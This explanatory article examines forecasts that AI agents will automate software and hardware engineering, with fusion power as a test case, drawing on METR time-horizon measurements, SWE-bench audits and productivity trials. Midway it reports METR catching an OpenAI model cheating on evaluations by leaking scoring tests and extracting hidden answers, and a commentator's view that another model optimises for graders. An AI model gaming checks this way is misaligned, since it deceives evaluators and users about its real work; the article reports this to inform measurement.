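# Will AI automate most software and hardware engineering, and what would that do to fusion and other sciences?

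## What is being forecast, and what do engineers and fusion researchers do?

Automated engineering is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to do work that human engineers now do. Software engineering means deciding what a program should do, writing its code, and testing, releasing and maintaining it. Hardware engineering means designing, analyzing, building and testing physical things, from chips to power plants. Companies in both fields have begun to give work to AI agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor, a simulator or a web browser. Some forecasters expect agents to do most engineering design and coding within ten or twenty years.

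Fusion power, which would make electricity from the kind of reaction that heats the sun, is a hard case for that forecast. Physicists have pursued it for about seventy years. Much of what remains is engineering, but that includes a lot of work in workshops and test halls as well as design.

### Three versions of the forecast

People who predict that AI will "do most engineering" may mean that AI will write most of the code, that it will complete most of the tasks, or that it will do the whole job without people. Commentators often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others.

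The easiest forecast to measure is the share of code that AI writes. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, though programmers would still have to specify what they were making and its overall design. Seven months later, the AI safety group Redwood Research estimated in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that AI wrote about half of the lines Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The estimate rises towards 90% if it includes every script that someone runs once and throws away. AI's share of merged lines had passed 80% by May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

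Anthropic sells a coding agent, so it is not a typical employer. DX, which measures developers' productivity, asks developers at several hundred organisations how much of their merged code AI wrote. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026) reports an average of about 30% for the first quarter of 2026. Its *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) reports a much higher share for the next quarter. These figures are developers' own guesses, and DX interprets the newer ones as the share of coding work that people delegate to AI, not the share of lines it wrote.

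The claim about tasks depends heavily on who draws up the list. O\*NET, the standard American database of occupations, includes entries as broad as analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) replaces such entries with more than sixty narrower tasks for the work of AI companies. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works end to end with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large chunks under close direction. At level 4, it does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves.

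Anthropic has since applied this scale to its own research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 Claude, Anthropic's model, worked at level 4 for 26% of the work, at level 3 or above for more than 90%, and at level 5 for none of it. So "AI does most of the tasks" is true of Anthropic only if level 3 counts as doing them.

The claim that AI will do whole jobs is much stronger, and its definitions vary too. AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), defines its Automated Coder milestone as an AI that replaces a project's entire coding staff. Choosing which experiments to run and learning from them belongs to a later milestone. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* uses a broader definition, AI that can do virtually all the remote work at any single company, though there may not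 be enough computing power to do so at every company at once. "Remote" excludes laboratory and factory work, which matters much more for building a magnet than for building a payments app.

Even enthusiasts tend to expect that some people will still be needed. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's agent Claude Code, told CNN that software engineering jobs would start to disappear before the end of 2026, according to Infobae's *El creador de Claude Code prevé que los empleos de ingeniero* (2026). In the same interview, he said he expected the job title to become something like "builder", for people who work with designers and decide what to make. Proxima Fusion, which designs fusion machines, is betting that AI will design the next era of hardware, provided that someone first builds the engineering platform to make it possible (*How AI changed the way we build at Proxima*, 2026). Proxima is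 building such a platform, so its forecast is also a statement of strategy.

### What "most" is a share of

The share of code lines that AI writes is a poor guide to the share of engineers' hours it takes over. Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Time Warp*, asked 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 how they had spent their last working week. Coding took about 11% of it, compared with 12% for meetings and communication. If AI wrote 90% of the lines and took over the same share of coding time, it would take over about a tenth of the week.

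Other surveys report a larger share of time spent on coding. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), participants reported spending 29% of the week writing code, 14% debugging and 10% running tests. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a survey by the software company JetBrains in which coding, defined broadly to include debugging and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does), takes more than 60% of the time.

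These shares limit how much AI can speed up a team. If AI takes over a share *s* of the hours and does that work instantly, while everything else takes as long as before, the team finishes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast.

| What AI takes over | Share of the week | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, in Kumar and colleagues' survey | 11% | 1.1 times |
| Writing code, in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* | 29% | 1.4 times |
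| Writing code, debugging and running tests, same study | 53% | 2.1 times |
| Coding in the broad sense, in the survey that *Knowledge Activation* cites | over 60% | over 2.5 times |

The input data are uncertain. Only 8% of the developers whom Kumar and colleagues invited gave complete answers, all worked for one company, and the survey took place during a security drive that may have distorted how they spent their week. AI can also shorten the hours spent on work other than coding, or lengthen them if it produces more code than people can review. Still, the spread from 1.1 to 2.5 comes almost entirely from what each survey counted as coding, so a forecast that doesn't define coding is uncertain across that whole range.

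AI's share of tasks can likewise differ from its share of wages. AI use already covers about 75% of computer programmers' tasks, according to an Anthropic estimate in International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026). But the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that programmers' employment will fall only 7% between 2025 and 2035. It also expects growth among software developers, whom it classes separately because they design systems and own projects. Junior work pays less per hour, so if agents take it first, AI's share of the wage bill will be smaller than its share of the hours.

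### One program and one pump

Whether an agent can take over a step depends heavily on whether the step has an automatic check, which is a test a computer can run to tell if the work is right, such as a software test, a simulation or a formal proof.

Suppose a hospital wants a program that texts patients before their appointments. Someone first decides who gets a message, when, and in which languages. No automatic check exists for that decision, so if it is wrong, the receptionists will find out. The next step is to design the architecture, which includes where the patient data is stored, which messaging service to use, and what happens when the service fails. A load test can show whether the design can handle ten thousand messages an hour, but no test can show that it will be easy to change in three years. Coding has the best checks of any step, because compilers and test suites run in seconds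 or minutes. But somebody still has to write the tests, and they cover only the cases that person thought of.

A colleague then reviews the code, and software can do part of this. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over past changes and concluded that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Security scanners find known weaknesses, but a lawyer has to decide whether the hospital may lawfully send health details by text. The team can check the release itself well by sending the new version to a few patients first and counting the failures. In maintenance, tests show when a supplier's update has broken something, but every request for a new feature goes back to the first step, where no check exists.

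Most of the checks apply to execution, the middle stage of software work, and agents have done best there. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide the work into deciding, executing and delivering. They argue that AI compresses execution, but that better models alone will not overcome what protects the other two stages. Anthropic agrees that its models lag people most in choosing goals, but it thinks this gap may close as others have. Whether AI will automate the whole job depends mainly on who is right.

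Now suppose the same hospital needs a new pump for its cooling system. People again set the requirements for flow, pressure, noise and years of service. Software can automatically check some of the detailed design by detecting parts that collide, computing stresses in the casing and simulating the flow of water. These checks are only as accurate as their models of the physics, and wear, vibration and corrosion are hard to model. Next, engineers order metal, machine it, measure the parts, assemble a prototype and run it on a test bench until something fails. Then they change the design and start again. Each round of designing, making and testing is called a build-test cycle. It may take a minute for a program, but it takes weeks for a pump and can take years for a large magnet.

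Computers can also check some of the physical steps. Engineers at ITER, the large international fusion experiment under construction in southern France, use computer vision to inspect welds, and they compare drone images and 3D scans with the design to spot deviations, according to ITER's *AI ignites innovation in fusion*. These checks show whether the builders followed the design, but engineers will learn whether the design itself was right when the machine runs.

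### How an agent works

A chatbot produces text that a person then copies to where it is needed, while an agent does the task itself by repeatedly planning, acting, observing the results and revising. Claude Code began as a prototype agent. Cherny gave a model access to his computer's command line and asked what music he was listening to, and the model wrote code to find out.

Anthropic describes a more serious case in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the agent little more than some text and access to the computers. The agent tested one setting at a time and used each result to choose the next test. It traced the fault to one obscure debugging option, reproduced the crash and confirmed a repair. This took about two hours, and Anthropic would have expected it to take two to three days.

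The loop depends on the agent observing the results of its work. Crashes and run times are unambiguous signals. On a standing test in which Claude must make a training program run faster without failing its correctness checks, the average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Where no such signal exists, something else has to judge the work. Anthropic's success rates for open-ended coding sessions come from another copy of Claude acting as judge, which is weaker evidence than a passed test. In hardware, an agent may have to wait six weeks for a prototype to test. It can get faster feedback from a simulator, but errors in the simulator then pass into the design.

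### Fusion in plain terms

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. Nearly all fusion projects plan to use two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, which fuse to produce helium and a neutron. Becker (2025) writes in *Nuclear fusion is the tech that could power AI* that fusion releases about four times as much energy per unit mass as nuclear fission and about four million times as much as burning coal. The neutron carries 80% of the energy by the standard values (14.1 of 17.6 million electronvolts), although Becker gives about 75%.

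Nuclei carry positive charge and repel one another, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, and in a gas that means a temperature above 100 million degrees. At such temperatures electrons separate from their nuclei and the gas becomes a plasma. A hot plasma also leaks energy, so heat alone will not do. Let *n* be the density of the plasma, *T* its temperature and *τ* its confinement time, roughly how long it would take to cool if the heating stopped. Neutrons escape, so only the helium nucleus, with its fifth of the energy, *E*, stays behind to warm the fuel. The plasma keeps itself hot if that warming at least matches the leak:

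*n*²⟨*σv*⟩*E*/4 ≥ 3*nT*/*τ*

Here ⟨*σv*⟩ measures how readily the nuclei fuse at a given temperature. Between about 100 and 200 million degrees it grows roughly as *T*², so the condition simplifies to *n* × *T* × *τ* exceeding about 3 × 10²¹, with *n* in particles per cubic metre, *T* in thousands of electronvolts and *τ* in seconds. The British engineer John Lawson worked out the original form of this condition in the 1950s.

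The main kinds of machine reach that product in different ways. A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets, together with a current through the plasma, hold a very thin plasma for seconds or longer. Operators must keep driving the current, and it can collapse suddenly. ITER is a tokamak, and so is SPARC, a much smaller machine that the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts. A stellarator, the kind that Proxima Fusion designs, is also a ring, but twisted external magnets do all the confining. This makes steady running easier, but the magnets are much harder to design and build. In inertial fusion, lasers crush a small capsule of fuel to enormous density, and the fuel burns before it can fly apart, so it doesn't need long confinement. Some companies, such as Pacific Fusion, want to crush the fuel with a pulse of electric current instead.

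Energy gain is the energy that fusion releases divided by the energy that goes into heating the fuel. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, became the first to pass a gain of 1. No tokamak had done so by May 2025, when Becker wrote. This definition leaves out losses in the facility's lasers, which draw roughly 100 times more energy from the grid than they deliver. A fuel capsule that releases twice the energy that reaches it therefore produces about 2% of the energy the lasers draw.

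Magnetic machines face a milder version of the same problem. A plasma that absorbs 50 megawatts of heating and has a gain of 10, which is ITER's goal, gives off 550 megawatts of heat in all. If turbines turn 40% of that into electricity, and the heating systems are also 40% efficient, the plant makes 220 megawatts and uses 125 for heating. Pumps and magnet refrigerators must run on the remaining 95.

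A plant that sells power must also run nearly all the time. SPARC will run for about 30 seconds at a time, because heat would otherwise overwhelm its magnets. A laser plant would need about one successful shot a second. The California laboratory achieved ignition five more times in the two and a half years after its first. Fortune (2026) reports that Commonwealth's planned commercial plant would supply 400 megawatts, enough for about 300,000 homes. Google DeepMind (2026), which develops AI for fusion, describes the past seventy years as fairly steady progress and says fusion's main product arrives only at the end of development.

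Fusion researchers disagree about how much of the remaining work is engineering. Brandon Sorbom, Commonwealth's chief science officer, told Becker that nothing in physics prevents commercial fusion within ten years. Tammy Ma, a leading scientist at the National Ignition Facility, rejects the idea that only engineering remains, because her own laboratory does not achieve ignition every time. If she is right, automated design will run into questions that only experiments can answer.

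### The engineering jobs in a fusion programme

The work divides into six jobs. In inertial fusion, the laser or pulse generator and the supply of fuel capsules replace the magnets.

| Job | What engineers settle | What a computer can check | What needs a real machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma shape | The form of the plasma and of the field around it | Whether the shape is an equilibrium, with magnetic force balancing pressure | How a burning plasma leaks heat |
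| Magnets | Coils, superconductors, supports, cooling | Field, forces and stresses | Whether joints and windings survive full current |
| Wall | The surfaces that face the plasma and carry off its exhaust | Heat loads and temperatures | Years of neutron damage |
| Breeding blanket | The layer that captures neutrons, makes new tritium and carries off heat | How much tritium the neutrons should make | Corrosion, and recovery of the tritium |
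| Control | Sensors, actuators and software that keep the plasma stable | The controller's behaviour in a simulator | Events that the simulator lacks |
| Plant | Turbines, fuel handling, repairs, buildings, licences | Layout, flows and estimated cost | Reliability over years |

Companies already do as much of this as they can on a computer. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *How NVIDIA AI and simulation libraries and Siemens tools can accelerate fusion* describes how the company keeps digital representations of SPARC alongside the physical machine, first to design it and later to plan its experiments. ITER names four problems common to all fusion projects: materials that resist neutrons, steady operation, extreme heat and the fuel cycle. Three of these mainly concern the wall and the blanket, where simulations have the least data to draw on. According to Becker, nobody had built a full-scale blanket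 by 2025, and no facility could expose materials to neutrons continuously, as a working reactor would.

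## How large a software task can AI agents finish?

Software is the easiest kind of engineering in which to measure AI agents because their work can be checked quickly and automatically. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR reports a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The length of a task is the time a skilled human needs to do it.

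A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the model can manage, though people often misread it as how long the model can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### How METR builds a time horizon

METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) combines two existing sets of tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, with 66 shorter tasks of METR's own. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score all of them. In one example, described on the software blog emptysqua.re, a specialist needs about eight hours to make a Python program run faster by moving its work to a graphics processor.

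METR then pays people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the agents get. These testers have about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, METR counts it as a four-hour task. When it has no reliable human times, METR uses experts' estimates.

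Each model attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success as tasks get longer:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a success rate of one half. The success rate is 80% when (*t*/*h*)^*β* equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

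The curves are quite flat, so the two horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's first set of tasks, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those two figures imply a *β* of about 0.58. On such a curve, doubling the length of a task from 4 hours 49 minutes lowers the chance of success only from 50% to about 40%, but the model fails about one in five tasks that would take a person half an hour.

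For someone who wants to hand over work without checking it, the 80% horizon is closer to what matters, and it has sometimes grown much more slowly. OpenAI's GPT-5 had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures quoted by a forum user, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes.

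A 50% success rate can also reflect consistent success on some tasks and consistent failure on others, a pattern that users can learn to exploit. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From a few minutes to at least 16 hours

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. The 50% horizons in the first five rows below come from those results. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May. The first three 80% values come from the older collection, and the last is the technology writer Ramez Naam's reading of METR's chart.

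| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Interval for the 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 27 minutes |
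| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | about 4 hours |

In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the 50% figures for 2025 are probably a little high.

METR found in its original paper that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On the larger collection, it doubled every 131 days from 2023 onwards and every 89 days from 2024 onwards. Several forecasts of automated engineering extend this trend, so it matters how much the trend depends on METR's choices.

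The growth rate seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including tasks that human testers tried and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analyst could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger testers. If it did, the doubling time could change too.

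Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether equal proportional increases in human time are equal increases in difficulty for AI. He fitted a flexible curve relating the two, using data from 228 tasks and 26 models. The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly harder for a model than one that takes a few minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

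This probably explains some of the fast growth since 2024. GPT-4o, released in May of that year, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour nine months later. Most of the easy stretch lies between those two horizons. Fithian's objection applies less to the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because his curve is close to METR's straight line above 30 minutes.

### Why METR distrusts its newest readings

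METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. One reason is that only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on just 5 of those, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

The estimates become less certain as models become more capable. METR estimates the 50% horizon from where a model starts to fail, and the latest models fail on relatively few of its tasks, so the result depends on a handful of the longest tasks. For Mythos Preview, the interval runs from about one working day to nearly seven.

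When METR ran the same tasks on different testing software, its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. METR says such differences are mostly noise, and they fall well within its uncertainty intervals, but they still matter when comparing two models released a few months apart.

Cheating has made the horizon even harder to measure. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. On one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to score it. On another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the 50% horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored such runs. The estimate is lower when they count as failures than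 when they count as successes.

That is a 25-fold range for one model, so the evaluation is weak evidence of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can finish. It is better evidence that a capable agent may find a way to pass an automatic check without doing the work. METR adds that the wording of its prompts may affect how often models cheat. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's post before publication, under the confidentiality agreement.

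METR responded to these problems with new tasks. It published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks than the old collection, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models' ability on tasks with automatic checks is still growing exponentially, but they are weaker on tasks that call for judgement.

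### Repairing real programs

METR's testers and agents start each task with none of the background that an employee would have. SWE-bench, another widely used test, draws on problems that users reported in popular open-source Python programs and the fixes that programmers made. An agent gets the report and the program as it stood before the fix. It edits the code, which must then pass tests that the agent has not seen, including both those that failed before the edit and those that already passed.

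SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these problems that people checked for clarity in 2024. Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, built a harder successor called SWE-bench Pro. Its problems are longer and come from a wider range of programs. Some of those programs are private, so the answers are less likely to be in models' training data.

Both depend on the quality of the hidden tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed. According to Epoch AI's page about the benchmark, at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. A test can do this, for example, by requiring a function name that the problem report never mentions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

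These two faults push scores in opposite directions. The bad tests affect at least 82 of the 500 problems, so an excellent agent could lose a lot of marks for correct work, while an agent that remembers the original fix can pass even an unfair test. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability, and a difference of a few points between two top models on it now means very little. METR has also had to repair its collection. In the January revision it removed 15 tasks and changed 53, generally because a description was confusing, an agent could easily game the task, or the scoring contained errors.

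Passing the tests is also a lower standard than writing code that a project will accept. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the SWE-bench solutions that had passed, for poor code quality or for ignoring the project's conventions. The article is a brief second-hand summary, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain. METR itself reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than under automatic scoring.

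### Agents at work inside companies

One of the largest projects that agents have completed is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Porting a program means rewriting it in another programming language so that it does the same things. Agents ported Bun's 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust in 11 days, or almost 49,000 lines a day, which is far faster than any person writes code.

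The Bun port does not show a time horizon of several years under METR's definition, which counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems, for example, are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of a port can be split in this way, file by file. The old program also already does what the new one should do, which settles the hardest question in advance and lets engineers compare the two. The port is therefore strong evidence that agents can finish very large jobs when somebody can divide the work and check it automatically, but much weaker evidence that they can write a new program of the same size.

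OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) has the most detailed published figures on ordinary work. It reports how often agents succeeded at tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them. Another AI agent judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out uncertain cases. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

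OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a second report published in November, extended the series. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. This is fast progress, but agents at a leading AI company still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Half a year earlier, METR had estimated that Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of completing tasks of at least 16 hours.

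The gap is wider at an 80% success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculated from company data that agents reach this rate on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. The time horizons he projected from Epoch AI's general index of model capability were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

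Part of that gap comes from whose time each side counts. METR's testers are new to every task, and METR's researchers have estimated that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied at OpenAI, a roughly threefold gap would remain. Naam is also comparing real data with a projection, since METR had not published a horizon for the newest models. The companies' data also cover only the tasks employees choose to delegate. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed the mix of tasks as the models improved. If they hand over harder work every month, the success rate will understate the models' progress.

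So the factor of 33 probably exaggerates how much METR's tests overstate what the models can do. There is little doubt that they do overstate it, though, and METR expects them to. Its tasks are self-contained, and it found in 2025 that agents did worse on messier ones. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists further differences from real work that METR acknowledges. The tasks involve no coordination with other people or agents, rarely limit the resources an agent can use, and rarely penalize mistakes. But success on OpenAI's own tasks has also risen quickly, though from a much lower base, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark is almost useless as evidence about automation.

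### Lines of code and engineering

Companies more often publish a simpler figure, the share of their code that AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Anthropic's share has since passed 80%.

The share of AI-written code can rise without agents doing more of the engineering. In a port like Bun's, agents write half a million lines without anyone deciding on a new feature. A line also counts as AI-written even if a programmer described the solution in detail and corrected the agent four times.

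OpenAI's September report gives a better idea of what agents contribute, because it sorts the text its agents produced by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of tasks in AI research. Every category had grown since January, notably code, technical help and monitoring experiments, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the text. By mid-August the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation, while people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

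OpenAI also points out that as agents take over some tasks, the ones they can't do will take up more of the researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

### What agents still fail at

OpenAI's success rates for agents vary by task. In November, agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run and 72% of attempts to answer technical questions. The rate was 35% for launching a training run, 29% for building the environments in which models train and are tested, and 25% for writing code that serves a model to users. Monitoring means watching for known signs of trouble. Code that serves a model has to work with many other systems at once, and its faults may appear only under heavy load, which could explain the low success rate.

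Agents also struggle to improve something that experts have already improved. In July 2026 METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. The agents started from a recent record and could spend up to $10,000 per run, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. METR estimates that people need roughly 16 hours of work for each 1%, so the better result equals about three working days of human work, though METR calls that estimate very uncertain. Claude made far larger gains on Anthropic's own speed-up test, but that test started from code that still had a lot of room for improvement.

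AI agents also struggle with ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from her employer, Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff, including the two that lead its capability index. Agents often have trouble working out what somebody wants. The commentator Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but misjudges what the user asked for, or produces work that would score well with an automatic grader instead. That is one writer's impression, although he says most of the feedback he has seen is negative. The fault he describes resembles the cheating METR found in an earlier OpenAI model.

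AI agents may be weakest at deciding what is worth doing. Researchers OpenAI surveyed still thought they were better than the models at picking promising directions and judging the quality of code and data. In its November update, METR tested a similar skill by asking models to design new evaluations. METR's staff scored the designs and judged none of them useful. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both results can be true only if METR's bar is lower than real usefulness. Either way, the models are improving at this kind of work, but METR's Matt Putz expects it to remain hard to establish trends on tasks without automatic checks.

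## Has faster coding led to faster delivery of software?

Agents write code far faster than people do, but a company gains only when the code reaches users. Researchers have measured AI's effect at each stage of that process, and the gains get smaller along the way. A programmer first saves a batch of related changes, called a commit. One or more commits then go into a pull request, a request for colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the project's shared code. From time to time, the team packages the merged code as a release, a numbered version that people can install.

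### How long a task takes

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the most careful measurement, but it is out of date. It describes a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen programmers did 246 tasks on large public projects that they had worked on for five years on average. They first listed real tasks they planned to do, each taking about two hours. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Fixing the list in advance matters because AI can inflate counts of lines or pull requests without more work getting done.

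Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning had forecast even larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

These programmers knew their projects very well, the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and fewer than half of the programmers had used the main AI editor before. The models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also much weaker than today's. The slowdown is therefore poor evidence about agents in 2026, but the gap between the programmers' perceived and measured speed is a good reason to distrust self-reports. Results also depend a lot on conditions. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined three company experiments with 4,867 developers, some of whom were randomly chosen to get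 an early code-completion tool. Those who used it completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, and less experienced developers gained most.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened tasks by 18% for ten programmers from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include no effect, and METR considers the results unreliable. The trial needed people willing to do half their work without AI, and many refused. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse. The missing tasks are likely to be the ones where AI helps most,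 so the true time savings are probably larger than 4% or 18%, but the trial can't show how much larger.

Surveys provide weaker evidence. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how AI had changed their work. The median estimates were that they worked three times as fast but that the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on how METR worded the question. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard when a simple chart would have been enough.

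METR doubts even the lower figures. Its own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains in value. It could see finished public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company gave its engineers twelve months to double the number of pull requests they merged, using AI. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

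The company hit its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Output changed very little when the officer announced the target. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started to use AI, and kept rising as they used it more.

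It is less clear how much of the doubling AI caused. He and colleagues compare each developer with their own earlier output, and with coworkers whose use of AI did not change in the same month. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with coworkers who had not yet adopted, give about 1.14 and 1.18 times, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use, but they are more confident that there is a gain than they are of its size. They also call the company a near-best case and treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

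Developers don't seem to have gamed the public target, for example by splitting one change into three. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and developers were active only about one more day a month. But nobody measured what the extra code was worth. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while output rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold, but was still only about $20.

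### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. A comparison with developers from the same year would have been less reliable, because so many were already using AI in private.

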